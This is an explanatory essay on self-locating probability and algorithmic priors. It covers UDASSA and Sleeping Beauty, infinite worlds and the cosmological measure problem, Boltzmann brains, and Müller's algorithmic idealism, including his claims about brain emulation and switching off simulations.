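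Some defenders of 1/3 let a description state the day and the coin in either order. "Heads" takes one bit and implies Monday, and "Tuesday" takes one bit and implies tails. Monday after tails takes two bits, but it has two descriptions, "Monday, tails" and "tails, Monday", which together have as much weight as either one-bit description. The three awakenings therefore have equal weight. But this count omits the two-bit descriptions "Monday, heads" and "tails, Tuesday". Including them gives Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday weights in the ratio 3 to 2 to 3, so heads has a probability of 3/8. A program must also create a world before it can find anyone there, which favours stating the coin first. If we count only descriptions that do so, the answer is 1/2 again.

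The methods differ again when Beauty hears that it is Monday. If every awakening takes the same number of bits to specify, the probability of heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With the self-delimiting number, it rises from 4/9 to 1/2, because Monday takes the same number of bits whichever way the coin landed. If the program chooses from a list, there are two possible answers. Solomonoff's predictor keeps its earlier weights and removes Tuesday, which leaves heads at 2/3. UDASSA can weigh the moment after the news separately. Only one awakening in each world includes this news, so tails no longer needs the extra bit, and the probability of heads is 1/2.

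The chocolate game in *Down with Solomonoff Induction* depends on this difference. Its predictor drops the extra bit after one copy dies. A commenter replies that the dead copy is still part of the world's history, so a program that follows a person from the beginning must still distinguish the two copies. The program could instead search for whoever will survive, but that instruction also takes bits, which are in the program from the start.

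### From observer-moments to forecasts

Rice raises another difficulty. Beauty's three awakenings are identical, so they correspond to one string, and UDASSA gives that string one weight. This weight measures how likely the experience is, not how likely the coin is to have landed heads. We can recover a probability for heads by grouping the programs according to the world they simulate. A predictor can also wait for the experimenters to announce the result and compare the weights of the moments in which it hears "heads" and "tails".

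That comparison assumes we know which moments may follow the present one. Dai put this question off in 1998, saying that probabilities for "I will observe X" also require a theory of identity. He added that nobody can test these probabilities, because at any time a person has only a present experience and its memories.

An ideal predictor must divide its probability among all the later moments in which someone remembers the present one. One natural rule is to divide it in proportion to their weights. Suppose someone copies you on Monday and then copies the copy on Tuesday. On Wednesday, three people remember being you on Sunday. If extraction programs find each of them by coordinates, the original has a third of the weight. If the programs start with you on Sunday and use one bit at each split, the original has half, and the other two have a quarter each. Solomonoff induction always gives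 a forecast, M(xa)/M(x), but that forecast depends on which kind of program is shorter.

### Room numbers

In all these cases, some copies may be easier to find than others, and UDASSA gives those copies more weight even if all the copies have identical experiences in the same world. A toy machine shows how large the differences can be. Its programs use three symbols, 0, 1 and a blank that marks the end, and each symbol is equally likely in a random program. To find someone in a row of identical rooms, the extraction program gives the room number in binary, and each extra digit divides that person's weight by 3.

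| Room | In binary | Weight compared with room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1010 | 1/27 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 digits | about 1 in 1.2 billion |

Now suppose you wake twice, once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other awakening. On this machine, you have a 75% chance of being in room 1. Someone offers you a bet that pays $30 if you are in room 1 and costs $70 if you are in room 2. It looks worth taking, since

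0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5

But you take the bet at both awakenings, so you win $30 once and lose $70 once. The person in room 2 is as real as the person in room 1, and it is hard to believe that a longer binary number on the door makes anyone less likely to be there. If the rooms were numbered 0 and 1, each number would take one digit, and the chances would be even.

Defenders of UDASSA can reply that the $40 loss comes from counting both awakenings equally, which they reject, but this reply is weak when the awakenings differ only in their number. The preference for room 1 is just as arbitrary if the weights are read as degrees of concern, although *an attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* describes caring more about simple places in simple universes as fairly normal.

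Another reply is that door numbers oversimplify the problem, and that the shortest real extraction program will treat people more evenly. This may be true, but nobody has shown it. Each added symbol divides a program's weight by 3 on this machine, and a program that has to distinguish many people needs many symbols. More even weights would also weaken the protection against the Presumptuous Philosopher, who avoids overconfidence only if extra observers count for less. Equal weights are impossible if there are infinitely many rooms.

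The objection is weaker if the predictor can learn. A forecast of 75% for room 1 gives the two copies an average loss of 1.21 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 50%. Suppose the experimenters repeat the procedure on every copy each night, and all the copies remember their earlier room numbers. Each possible sequence of room numbers then belongs to one person, as with the numbered clones, and most of these sequences look like fair coin tosses.

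If describing the hypothesis of fair coin tosses takes 10 bits, nobody's total loss can be more than 10 bits above that of someone who always says 50%. A forecast of 75% adds an average of 0.21 bits a night to the loss, so the copies can't keep making it for more than about 50 nights on average. The person who always wakes in room 1 will go on expecting room 1, but almost everyone else will learn to say 50%. This learning doesn't improve the first forecast, or any forecast about a situation that occurs only once.

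### Nobody knows the shortest extraction program

A second objection is that we can do the calculation only for cases like the toy machine. Suppose a row of rooms contains ten identical people if a coin lands heads and ninety if it lands tails. Room numbers and ceiling heights both increase from left to right. A program that reads door numbers favours people on the left, while one that looks for the tallest room favours people on the right.

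SIA gives heads 10% and SSA gives it 50%, however the observers are described. UDASSA's answer depends on how the program picks out an observer. It is 50% if the program chooses from a list, 10% if every observer takes the same number of bits to specify, and about 48% if the program uses the self-delimiting numbers above. The shortest program might use another method, and we have no practical way to find that program.

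One response is to treat the shortest program as another unknown. Someone who has no idea which of the ten people is easiest to find might as well give each a tenth of the probability, which restores equal weights within a world. But this doesn't help to choose between 10% and 50% for heads, because there is no obvious symmetry to rely on in that case.

The objection is serious for people who want to use UDASSA, or who recommend it because it gives attractive answers. They can usually think of an extraction program that gives the answer they want, but they would need to show that no shorter program gives a different one. The objection matters less for an ideal predictor, which by stipulation knows the weights of all programs and so doesn't need to guess which extraction program is shortest. But we can't check whether its forecasts are sensible.

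The simplest extraction programs might not pick out people at all. Finney admits that favouring objects with high weight seems to suggest "that you might be a table, or the number 3", and recommends considering only objects similar in nature and complexity to ourselves. A predictor that starts with its own data excludes dissimilar objects automatically, since a program that prints a quark's history doesn't print the predictor's record. But a program that computes someone's observations from data about quarks may be long, and its length may differ greatly between a human and a machine.

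### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano argues in an essay that counting simulated people equally leads to contradictions, and illustrates the alternative with a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of a person. Someone splits it down the middle into two computers, each one atom thick, and both keep running the simulation.

If every computer counts as one observer, the split creates a second observer, but it is hard to say when. The two layers might have been able to run independently even while they were touching. Or they might separate but still compare their results every second and destroy themselves if the results differ. Any line between one observer and two seems arbitrary.

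UDASSA doesn't need such a line, at least on Christiano's account. The split doubles the number of copies, but makes each of them harder to specify. If it took L bits to find the thick computer, it takes L + 1 to find either half, because the program must also say which one. The total weight is the same before and after:

2^−L = 2^−(L+1) + 2^−(L+1)

It follows that the thick computer has as much weight as two thin ones. If a thick computer and a thin one run people with the same memories, and the person on the thick computer is about to see red while the person on the thin one is about to see blue, each should give red a probability of 2/3. Someone on the thick computer who valued their own weight would also have to think that losing one layer of atoms was as bad as a 50% chance of being switched off, although they couldn't notice the loss.

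These conclusions about thickness hold only if the extraction program selects individual layers or atoms. A program that searches for a pattern of electric currents might find the thick computer no more easily than the thin one, so the forecast for red would be 1/2. Another program might find the computer at an early time and then follow it. Removing a layer would barely affect this program, but after a split it would need one more bit to specify which half to follow. The total weight would therefore stay constant in a split, and it would not depend on thickness. Christiano's answer about splitting is compatible with more extraction programs than the claim that thicker computers count for more is.

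Rice's page includes a harder case, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits to his former student Andy Drucker. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose someone runs an encrypted simulation of your brain and hides the only key in another galaxy. To anyone without the key, the computer is just turning random-looking strings into other random-looking strings.

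An extraction program can still read the experience, but it has to locate both the computer and the key. If locating the key takes another 300 bits, the experience has 2^300 times less weight than an unencrypted one. Destroying the key wouldn't remove the remaining weight, because the program can look for the key at an earlier time. One could also interpret a brick wall as a brain under some elaborate code, but no key to that code exists anywhere in the universe, so the program would have to contain the whole code.

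### Dai's reasons for giving the idea up

Dai (2007) later rejected UDASSA in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, which describes a prisoner whose mind runs on a mad scientist's computer. The scientist rolls a fair ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 duplicates of the prisoner. He then asks whether the die landed on 0. Any duplicates give the same answer as the prisoner, and if it is right, the scientist will support the prisoner's family.

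If we treat the ten results as ten equally weighted universes, the one with a 0 contains 91 prisoners and the others contain nine in total. The prisoner should therefore be 91% confident of a 0, but should still answer "no", because doing so supports the family in nine universes out of ten. Dai concludes that good decisions depend on the weights of the outcomes one cares about, and that the probability of being a particular observer is useless here.

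Finney replied that the prisoner would make the same choice even if the 91 copies had lived apart for days and become different people. Most people would then agree that the prisoner is probably in the larger group, so a choice that ignores this probability is no evidence against it. This reply seems right, and it is stronger for a predictor that has no family and only has to forecast the die. The figure of 91% also assumes that every copy takes an equally long description to locate. If the program chooses them from a list, the probability of a 0 is still 10%.

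Dai's other objections concern the universal distribution itself. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, points out that there are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own distribution, and that we don't know what could justify choosing one. Finney had already conceded the point in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, and could only hope that one machine would someday prove to be the obvious choice. Dai also objects that computation is only a small part of mathematics, so the distribution leaves out worlds that no program can generate.

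Supporters of UDASSA can point out that the complexity of another sampling rule limits how far that rule can outperform it, as King and Ravid note in *UDASSA*. This is the same kind of bound as the one on Solomonoff's predictor, so using UDASSA instead of a rule that takes k bits to state adds at most k bits to the total loss. The bound holds only for rules whose probabilities add up to 1, which excludes SIA with a prior based on program length.

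The guarantee is of little use to Beauty because she makes only one forecast. Her answer depends on whether tails requires one extra bit, which can depend on the choice of universal machine.

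## Infinite worlds and Boltzmann brains

Rules that treat observers equally need a finite number of observers, but the world may contain infinitely many. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) noted that the leading cosmological theories of the time described an infinite world with infinitely many planets and stars.

No uniform probability distribution exists over an endless list, so if infinitely many people share Bob's memories, he can't give each of them the same probability of being him. If he gave each person a probability of one in a trillion, the first trillion would add up to 1, leaving nothing for the rest. Any other probability above zero fails the same way. If he gave each person a probability of zero, the total would be zero, but it should be 1 because Bob is certain to be one of them.

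One might ask instead what fraction of these people are about to see red. Suppose infinitely many will see red (R1, R2, R3, ...) and infinitely many will see blue (B1, B2, B3, ...). We can list them in different orders and see what value the fraction who will see red approaches as we go down each list.

| Order | Start of the list | Fraction who see red |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | R1, B1, R2, B2, R3, B3, … | 1/2 |
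| Two reds for each blue | R1, R2, B1, R3, R4, B2, … | 2/3 |

Both lists contain the same people, each exactly once. B1000, for example, is in place 2,000 on the first list and place 3,000 on the second. Other orders can give any fraction, and in some the fraction never settles. If we list one red, two blues, four reds, eight blues and so on, it swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

A more natural order is by distance from some location. We can draw a sphere around that location, find what fraction of the people inside who have Bob's memories will see red, and let the sphere grow. If the fraction approaches the same limit wherever we put the centre, we can use that limit as the probability.

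This also lets the predictor distinguish between Bostrom's two theories of the background radiation. If the radiation's temperature were 3.1 degrees, only a tiny fraction of the observers in a large sphere would measure 2.7.

The method works if observers are spread fairly evenly. It gives no answer if the fraction does not converge. In relativity, a region of spacetime also has no unique radius. Other ways of taking the limit can give different answers.

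### The measure problem

Cosmologists face this difficulty in the theory of eternal inflation. Inflation is a burst of exponential expansion in the early universe. In many versions of the theory, it ends in some places but continues in others, so it keeps producing pocket universes forever, and these may have different physical constants. To predict what we should observe, cosmologists need a measure, a rule for weighting the infinitely many places where an observation could occur. The theory doesn't supply one, and this gap is called the measure problem.

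A common approach is to count everything up to some cutoff time and let the cutoff go to infinity. In a universe of constant size, the region near the edge of a huge sphere holds a negligible share of its contents, so the exact position of the edge rarely matters. But if growth is exponential, with the number of pocket universes doubling every second, about half of those that form before the cutoff form in the last second, however late the cutoff is.

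The choice of clock therefore affects the answer. If we measure time with a clock carried along with the expansion, young pocket universes vastly outnumber old ones. In the doubling example, universes that formed a minute later are 2^60, or about a billion billion, times as numerous. Smeenk explains that on this measure observers in a universe 13 billion years old should vastly outnumber those in one 13.7 billion years old, like ours. Cosmologists call this the youngness paradox and reject the measure because of it. A clock based on how much each region has expanded can avoid the paradox. Some cosmologists instead count only the observers near a single path through spacetime, but the result then depends on where the path starts.

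Smeenk also describes two estimates of the probability that the early universe inflated enough to explain what we see. One is close to 1 and the other is 10^−80. They appear to conflict because one applies the measure at an early time and the other at a late time.

In *Self-Locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Arntzenius and Dorr (2016) develop a Bayesian framework that covers infinite populations and makes sense of how cosmologists reason about them. In Bayesian terms, a cosmological measure acts as a prior over where one is. Cosmologists can try several measures and drop those with absurd consequences, but an ideal predictor needs its prior before the first observation.

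### How SIA becomes certain that the world is infinite

SSA divides the number of observers with my data by the number in my reference class, and this ratio is undefined if both numbers are infinite. SIA weights each possible world by its number of observers, so if even one possible world has infinitely many, the weights can't be normalized into probabilities.

Suppose someone rolls a fair 100-sided die, creates one person if it lands on 1 to 99, and creates N people if it lands on 100. Under SIA, the odds of the one-person world against the N-person world are 99 to N, or about 1 to 10,000 if N is a million. As N grows without limit, the probability of the one-person world falls to zero. *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* reaches this result by arguing that you are 99 times as likely to be the only person in the small world as to be any particular person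 in the infinite one, but the infinite world has infinitely many people you could be.

The essay accepts this conclusion but adds that a real person should allow for being wrong about the rule. A predictor that simply follows SIA will stay certain no matter what any experiment shows. This certainty doesn't help it forecast, because it still can't divide its probability equally among the infinitely many people it might be. It also can't compare an infinite world where people like it are common with one where they are rare, since both contain infinitely many of them.

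### Weights with a finite total

Weights based on description length avoid these infinities. On the toy machine that finds people by room number, if room 1 has a weight of 1, rooms 2 and 3 have 1/3 each, and the four rooms with three-digit binary numbers have 1/9 each. Each further digit doubles the number of rooms but divides the weight of each by 3, so each group has 2/3 of the total weight of the group before it:

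1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 3

| Occupied rooms | Total weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.667 |
| 7 | 2.111 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.999 |
| Infinitely many | 3 |

A corridor with a million rooms has 99.97% of the weight of an infinite corridor. If a fair coin decides which corridor to build, someone who wakes in one of the rooms should give the infinite corridor a probability of 50.01%, whereas SIA gives it 100%.

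The probability of seeing a given colour is also definite. If people in odd-numbered rooms see red and those in even-numbered rooms see blue, the reds have a total weight of 2 and the blues 1, so the probability of red is 2/3. The order in which we list the people doesn't matter, because positive numbers with a finite total have the same total in any order. But the probability still depends on an arbitrary choice of how to describe the rooms. If someone renumbered them so that the blues had the odd numbers, the probability of red would be 1/3.

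The drawback, as with two rooms, is that some identical observers count for more than others. Someone in the infinite corridor should be 56% confident of being in one of the first three rooms, although all the rooms look the same. With a million rooms, we could avoid this by giving each person a millionth of the probability. With infinitely many, any rule that assigns ordinary probabilities has to favour some people, because at most a hundred can have a probability of 1% or more, at most a million can have a millionth or more, and so on. Description length is one way to decide whom to favour.

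Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) find in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* that unequal weights also lead to puzzles about how our beliefs should follow known chances. We can build an example with the toy machine. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you wake in room 1 or room 2, and nobody else exists. If the machine can find you only by room number, you should again be 75% confident of room 1, even though you haven't seen the coin. A program that looks for the only person in the building would remove the bias only if it were short enough to dominate.

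### How Boltzmann brains could outnumber us

Dogramaci and colleagues find unequal weights attractive mainly because equal weights can lead to scepticism. The best-known example involves the Boltzmann brain, a short-lived observer that forms by random fluctuation, with false memories of an ordinary past.

In the standard model of cosmology, the universe keeps expanding until almost nothing is left except empty space. Azhar and colleagues explain that quantum theory gives this space a tiny temperature, T, and that random fluctuations can produce any object, with a probability proportional to

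e^(−E/T)

where E is the object's energy, in the same units as T. The temperature is about 2 × 10^−34 electronvolts. One kilogram of matter has an energy of about 6 × 10^35 electronvolts, so E/T is about 3 × 10^69. The chance of getting a brain in any particular place and moment is absurdly small, but it isn't zero. If empty space lasts forever, infinitely many brains will form, whereas ordinary life ends when the stars burn out. Some of these brains will have exactly your present memories.

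Nearly all Boltzmann brains will be alone. Every extra kilogram multiplies the probability of a fluctuation by e^(−3 × 10^69), so a brain that forms along with a planet is far rarer than one that forms in empty space. The lone brain has one moment of experience and then dissolves.

The measure determines whether Boltzmann brains outnumber normal observers, and by how much. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) takes the simplest case, picking an observer at random from one bubble universe that contains a few normal observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains. With a cutoff based on local expansion, the ratio of Boltzmann brains to normal observers is finite and can be large or small. Under the cutoff that leads to the youngness paradox, Boltzmann brains don't dominate.

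To avoid infinities, Azhar and colleagues suppose that the universe ends after an extremely long but finite time. Under the PSLI, you should then expect the world to dissolve around you at any moment. The fact that it doesn't looks like excellent evidence against the theory. Page suggested in 2008 that empty space might therefore have to decay within billions of years, before Boltzmann brains could outnumber ordinary observers.

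### Useless theories and theories that undermine themselves

Azhar and colleagues think the argument can't end there. If the theory is true, you are probably a Boltzmann brain whose memory of a stable world is an accident, so you can't use that memory to refute the theory.

They compare two theories. On T1, every observer in your state is ordinary. On T2, only a fraction q are. Suppose you find the theories equally likely and q is one in a trillion.

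| | You are ordinary | You are a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| T1 is true | 1/2 | 0 |
| T2 is true | one in 2 trillion | almost 1/2 |

Only an ordinary observer can do science. The case in which T2 is true and you can do science has negligible probability. Azhar and colleagues therefore reject theories dominated by Boltzmann brains as useless, though they admit they have no sound way to show that such theories are false.

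This may be good advice for a scientist choosing what to work on, but a predictor has to weight every possibility by its probability. With these figures, it would put almost 50% on the world dissolving. If the world then stayed as it was, the probability of T2 would fall to about one in a trillion, provided the predictor could trust its record. Solomonoff's predictor takes its record as given, so every moment in which the world doesn't dissolve is evidence against T2. But an observer with only its present memories has to consider that it may have just formed, with the memory of those moments already in place.

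The physicist Sean Carroll makes a related argument in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*. If our observations and reasoning lead us to a theory of the universe which implies that we are probably Boltzmann brains, we have no grounds for trusting those observations or that reasoning, because a Boltzmann brain's memories and reasoning are random. We therefore have no grounds for believing the theory. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, because they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed".

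The argument removes our reason to believe the theory without making it less likely to be true. Carroll proposes giving unstable theories a prior of zero or nearly zero. Azhar and colleagues object that these theories are flawed because nobody can use them, not because they are hard to believe. A predictor whose prior comes from program length can't adopt Carroll's proposal. An eternal, stable empty space may have a shorter program than one that decays in time, and the predictor can't use a program's implications for observers to lower that program's prior.

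Others think ordinary evidence is enough. In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017), Page counts observations, assuming that each ordinary observer makes many and each Boltzmann brain makes one. Suppose two theories both predict 10^24 ordinary observers who make a billion observations each, but one theory also predicts 10^45 Boltzmann brains. Under that theory, only one observation in a trillion belongs to an ordinary observer. An ordinary observation therefore favors its rival by a trillion to one, and the theory remains as probable as its rival only if its prior was a trillion times higher.

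Page's calculation treats our observation as a random one from the whole universe. Under SIA the factor of a trillion would cancel, as the factor of 1,001 did for the Jovians. Azhar and colleagues also doubt that a Boltzmann brain could follow and check the calculation. This doubt matters less for an ideal predictor, which by assumption calculates correctly, but its record could still be false.

One could also try to leave Boltzmann brains out of the count. Azhar and colleagues discuss the physicist Richard Gott's suggestion that Boltzmann brains aren't intelligent observers, since they wouldn't last long enough to pass a conversation test. But any real test has a finite number of questions, and in a large enough universe, more Boltzmann brains than ordinary people would answer them all.

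### Finding Hamlet in a library of all books

If observers are weighted by description length, the number of Boltzmann brains may not matter. Suppose a world contains a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal, next to a library of every possible million-character book. A program that prints the text of *Hamlet* from somewhere in this world could have taken it from the pedestal or from one of the library's many copies.

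Suppose that *Hamlet* has 180,000 characters, at five bits each. The address of a book in the library takes 5 million bits. About 2^4,100,000 of the books begin with *Hamlet*, since the remaining 820,000 characters can be anything. Their total weight is

2^4,100,000 × 2^−5,000,000 = 2^−900,000

Longer books would mean more copies of the play but also longer addresses, so the total would stay the same. Letting the play start anywhere in a book saves only about 20 bits. A program could compress the address only about as far as it could compress the play. If "print the book on the pedestal" takes 1,000 bits, the text almost certainly came from the pedestal.

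Boltzmann brains are like the copies in the library. With one brain in every e^(3 × 10^69) places, the coordinates of a typical one take about 4 × 10^69 bits, compared with Hutter's estimate of 330 bits for a person. A program could avoid specifying coordinates by searching for brains and counting them as it finds them. But brains that form by chance have random memories, so the program must still pick out one with yours, which takes about as many bits as recording the memories directly. Adding more brains doesn't help, because the fraction with your memories stays the same.

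An ordinary observer's memories also contain accidents, which take bits to specify, but many of the memories have a common cause. One rotating planet can explain ten thousand remembered sunrises, while a fluctuation has to produce each memory separately. Suppose your memories take a billion bits to record, and physics and an ordinary past account for all but 100 million. Specifying the ordinary observer then takes about 900 million fewer bits than specifying the Boltzmann brain.

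These figures are guesses, but the margin is so large that the choice of universal machine is unlikely to reverse it, whereas that choice could reverse the one-bit margin that decides Sleeping Beauty's answer. The argument depends on the observer having rich memories. An observer whose whole state fitted into 100 bits might be as easy to produce by chance as to find on a planet.

### How the verdict depends on the measure

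In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) argue that physics alone can't settle the dispute. They imagine Freya, who lives on Earth in a universe that also contains many copies of her produced by random fluctuations. They ask what she will see when she next looks through her telescope, rather than whether she is a Boltzmann brain. The Freya on Earth will see the usual microwave background, while almost all the copies will see disordered radiation.

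As with Bob and Sally, a complete physical theory doesn't identify which of the N Freyas is asking. So if M of them are Boltzmann brains, the seemingly obvious rule that she should expect disorder with probability M/N is an addition to the physics. Jones and Müller note that this rule must fail if there are infinitely many copies, and conclude that nobody can reject a cosmological theory for predicting too many Boltzmann brains without first choosing a rule for self-location. *Against Self-Location* likewise denies that rationality alone requires indifference, and suggests that this may undermine some reasoning about Boltzmann brains.

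Jones and Müller show how much the choice matters by replacing the count with M(xy)/M(x), where x is Freya's memory and y is what she sees next. Disordered radiation has no connection with anything she remembers, so it doesn't compress well together with x, while another ordinary night sky does. She should therefore expect the ordinary sky, however many copies there are. *Law without law* (2017), which sets out Müller's own theory, gives an example with one ordinary Bob and 10^90 Boltzmann brains, in which the universal distribution favours an ordinary observation even though counting favours a strange one by 10^90 to 1.

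*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) goes further and attributes the problem to the observer's prior rather than to Boltzmann brains. Under the uniform distribution over histories that Hutter rejected, an observer should expect all order to vanish at the next moment, even in a universe without Boltzmann brains. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help if every state of the universe is treated as equally likely, because nearly all of those states are disordered. A reliable one-gigabyte memory doesn't help either, because it lets the observer be confident of at most about a gigabyte's worth of order in the whole universe. Any observer therefore needs a prior that favours order, and Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that with a universal prior the number of Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a theory.

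They are right that counting possible states leads to the same scepticism as counting brains. But a scientist could favour simple laws and still count observers equally within the world those laws describe, as Azhar and colleagues do, and this leads back to the sceptical conclusion. To avoid it, the scientist has to apply the preference for simplicity to observers as well as to laws.

In *Realism about the external world*, the philosopher Kelvin McQueen objects to Müller's version. An insect crawling towards the edge of a table may have signs of the edge in its nervous system without being aware of them, so a full description of the insect would make its fall predictable. A Boltzmann brain's outer layers might similarly carry traces of the hot chaos around it. If x includes those traces, the brain's dissolving is no longer a surprising continuation of x.

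Müller replies that the great majority of Boltzmann brains in a given state have almost no correlation with their surroundings, because a correlation would make the fluctuation even less likely. One can add that a brain with scorched outer layers isn't in the same state as a healthy one, if the state includes those layers. The difficulty remains for people, who are aware of only part of their state and can't check the rest. A predictor that forecasts from its complete record doesn't have this problem, because a trace outside the record isn't part of x.

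## Starting from the observer without assuming a world

The rules compared so far assume a world with observers in it and then divide its probability among them. In *Law without law* and the less technical *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026), the physicist Markus Müller instead takes as basic only an observer's current state and the probability of each possible next state, and tries to derive the world from these.

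The later paper begins with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it in a simulated world. The patient asks whether they will really wake up there. The doctor replies that there is nothing to ask, because they both know that a person will die and a computer will run a program. Asking the simulated person wouldn't settle the question, because they would remember the hospital bed and say yes either way.

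Jones and Müller call this kind of gap Restriction A. A physical theory has it when it gives no joint probability distribution for what all the agents in some situation will observe. If there is only one agent, like the patient, the theory gives that agent no prediction. Müller regards this as a defect, because the patient can do the experiment and something must determine the result. If there are several agents, Müller accepts the gap and concludes that they may not fundamentally share a world.

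### Observer states and their successors

An observer state is a finite string of bits containing everything in the observer at one moment, including memories and sensations it isn't aware of. Every finite string counts as a state, though very few resemble anything alive. Müller postulates that an observer in state x next acquires the bit a with probability

P(a | x) = M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

This is Solomonoff's rescaled forecast, but Müller treats it as an objective chance that applies even to observers without beliefs. The chance depends only on x, so the observer's surroundings and the number of its copies don't affect it.

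Observers in this "bit model" never forget anything, because every later state begins with x. Müller would prefer a rule that lets states lose information, but is still looking for one that preserves the theorems.

The formula also requires a universal machine. Müller doesn't choose one, and counts as predictions only the statements that hold for every machine. Any machine will do for a calculation, as long as it stays the same when new bits arrive. Müller compares this to the step from classical to quantum physics. Just as quantum theory gives probabilities without determining the outcome, the bit model gives a set of probability distributions without determining which one is correct. One advantage is that it doesn't matter how we write states as bits. For example, swapping every 0 and 1 leaves the set of allowed distributions unchanged.

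### From chances to laws

Müller's first theorem is that a regularity that has held for a long time will probably continue. The regularity can be any yes-or-no property of a state that a program can check, provided that after every yes, at least one of the two possible next bits would give another yes. If every answer so far has been yes, the chance that the next answer is no tends to zero as the record grows.

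The proof uses a program that constructs an endless string, choosing each bit so that the string always passes the test. M gives every beginning of that string at least some fixed weight c, so the chance of passing the first n tests never falls below c. This chance is the product of the chances of passing each test, so the chances of failure can add up to at most ln(1/c), which is about 14 when c is 2^−20.

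The theorem is weaker than it looks, because it applies both to "the last bit is a 1" and to "the last bit is a 1 until the millionth bit and a 0 afterwards". An observer who has seen half a million 1s has evidence for both. The simpler regularity usually has a larger c and so becomes reliable sooner, but the theorem only concerns the long run.

The second theorem, which Müller calls inverse Solomonoff induction, concerns laws. The ordinary convergence theorem requires data from a computable distribution, but here the data come from P, which no program can compute. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for a distribution μ. Müller proves that for every computable μ,

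the chance that P's forecasts converge to μ's is at least 2^−K(μ)

This is because M gives every string at least 2^−K(μ) times its probability under μ. By the ordinary theorem, the set of infinite strings on which the forecasts converge has probability 1 under μ, so it has probability at least 2^−K(μ) under P.

So a law that takes 10 bits to describe has a chance of at least about one in a thousand. If the laws of physics take 16,000 bits, the low end of Hutter's guess, the guaranteed chance is only 2^−16,000. The theorem guarantees simpler laws a higher chance, but it doesn't show that an observer is likely to end up with any computable law, and Müller doesn't know whether observers always do. They would if M were a mixture of only computable distributions, because drawing data from a mixture amounts to picking one member at random and following it. But M also includes members that programs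 can only approximate from below.

If the forecasts converge to a simple μ, some short program generates the observer's data by reading random bits, processing them in its memory and occasionally printing a bit. The observer can predict what comes next by modelling the rest of this computation, which Müller identifies with the external world. This world follows simple rules, involves chance and started in a simple state, which an observer reasoning backwards might call the Big Bang. Müller regards such computations as extremely convenient fictions, and no actual machine needs to run them.

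The program for μ has to print this particular observer's data, so its length includes the bits that specify the observer's place in the world as well as those that specify the laws. Müller keeps the bits Hutter counts for locating the observer but gives them a new meaning, because they now help determine how likely an observer is to find itself in such a universe.

### Whether other observers share the world

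Suppose Alice meets Bob in a world of this kind. The laws of her world give probabilities, which Müller calls P3rd, for what Bob's brain will record next. The postulate gives Bob's own chances, P1st. If the two differed greatly, Alice could be almost certain to watch Bob see the sun rise while Bob himself was almost certain to see something else.

Müller's third theorem rules this out in the long run. It assumes that a program can read Bob's state out of Alice's world, that this state grows one bit at a time without losing any (Bob never forgets), and that it never stops growing (Bob never dies). His data then come from a computable distribution, so by Solomonoff's ordinary theorem the difference between P1st and P3rd tends to zero, with probability 1 under the probabilities of Alice's world.

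If Bob has a short record, the probabilities Alice assigns to his future can differ from those that hold from his own point of view. Müller argues, without a full proof, that they will differ if Bob's state is much simpler than a description of the world's laws and his place in that world. A state of 100 bits can't reveal 16,000 bits of physics, but a lifetime of human memories might. *Law without law* calls the simple Bob a "probabilistic zombie", which *Algorithmic Idealism* changes to "probabilistic changeling". Alice still meets someone with experiences, but what she sees happen to him was unlikely from his own point of view.

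Changelings can also have rich memories. Müller imagines that you are simulating a simple world with an inhabitant called Charlie, and one day you put a giant pink rabbit next to Charlie's house. You haven't altered Charlie's state, so the chances of what Charlie experiences next are the same as before. Charlie will probably go on to experience a world without the rabbit, and the person you see reacting to it on your screen is a rare continuation of Charlie.

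The same reasoning seems to apply to much more ordinary events. Suppose Alice has looked under a cup and seen that a fair coin landed heads, and no trace of the coin has reached Bob. The theorem compares two probabilities given Bob's record alone, and both give him about a 1/2 chance of seeing heads when he lifts the cup. Most people would say that this 1/2 reflects Bob's ignorance and that he is certain to see heads. On Müller's postulate, 1/2 is the actual chance, so the observer in Bob's state may go on to see tails while Alice talks to a Bob who saw heads.

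This weakens Müller's reply to the charge of solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. Müller points out that every observer state exists as a piece of mathematics, so there are many other minds, and that P1st and P3rd agree for the people we normally meet. But agreement about probabilities doesn't guarantee that Alice and Bob see the same side of the coin. A predictor in Bob's position would still forecast 1/2 on either view.

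### Emulation, shutdown and death

On this theory, the patient's chance of waking in the simulation depends on how simply the simulated experiences continue the patient's present state. An elaborate paradise designed for one customer would be an unlikely continuation. Whether the company runs the program makes almost no difference, because the simulated world exists mathematically either way. Müller advises the patient to "be hopeful".

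Müller draws a similar conclusion about switching simulations off. A closed simulation receives nothing from outside except random bits. The chances of what its inhabitants will experience depend on its program, which is the same mathematical object whether or not anyone runs it. So Müller holds that starting a closed simulation creates nobody, stopping it kills nobody, and tormenting someone inside it does not make anyone more likely to suffer. Running it only adds one more explanation of the inhabitants' data, "our world with this simulation in it", which has very little weight. In an open simulation, information enters from outside, and as it accumulates, the best explanation of the inhabitants' data comes to include the outside world. People outside can then help or harm them.

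The theorems are about strings, so they don't by themselves establish that running a program makes no difference. That conclusion also needs the postulate that only these strings and their chances matter to what someone experiences. Anyone who thinks that a simulated person suffers only if a computer runs the program can reject this postulate and still accept all the mathematics.

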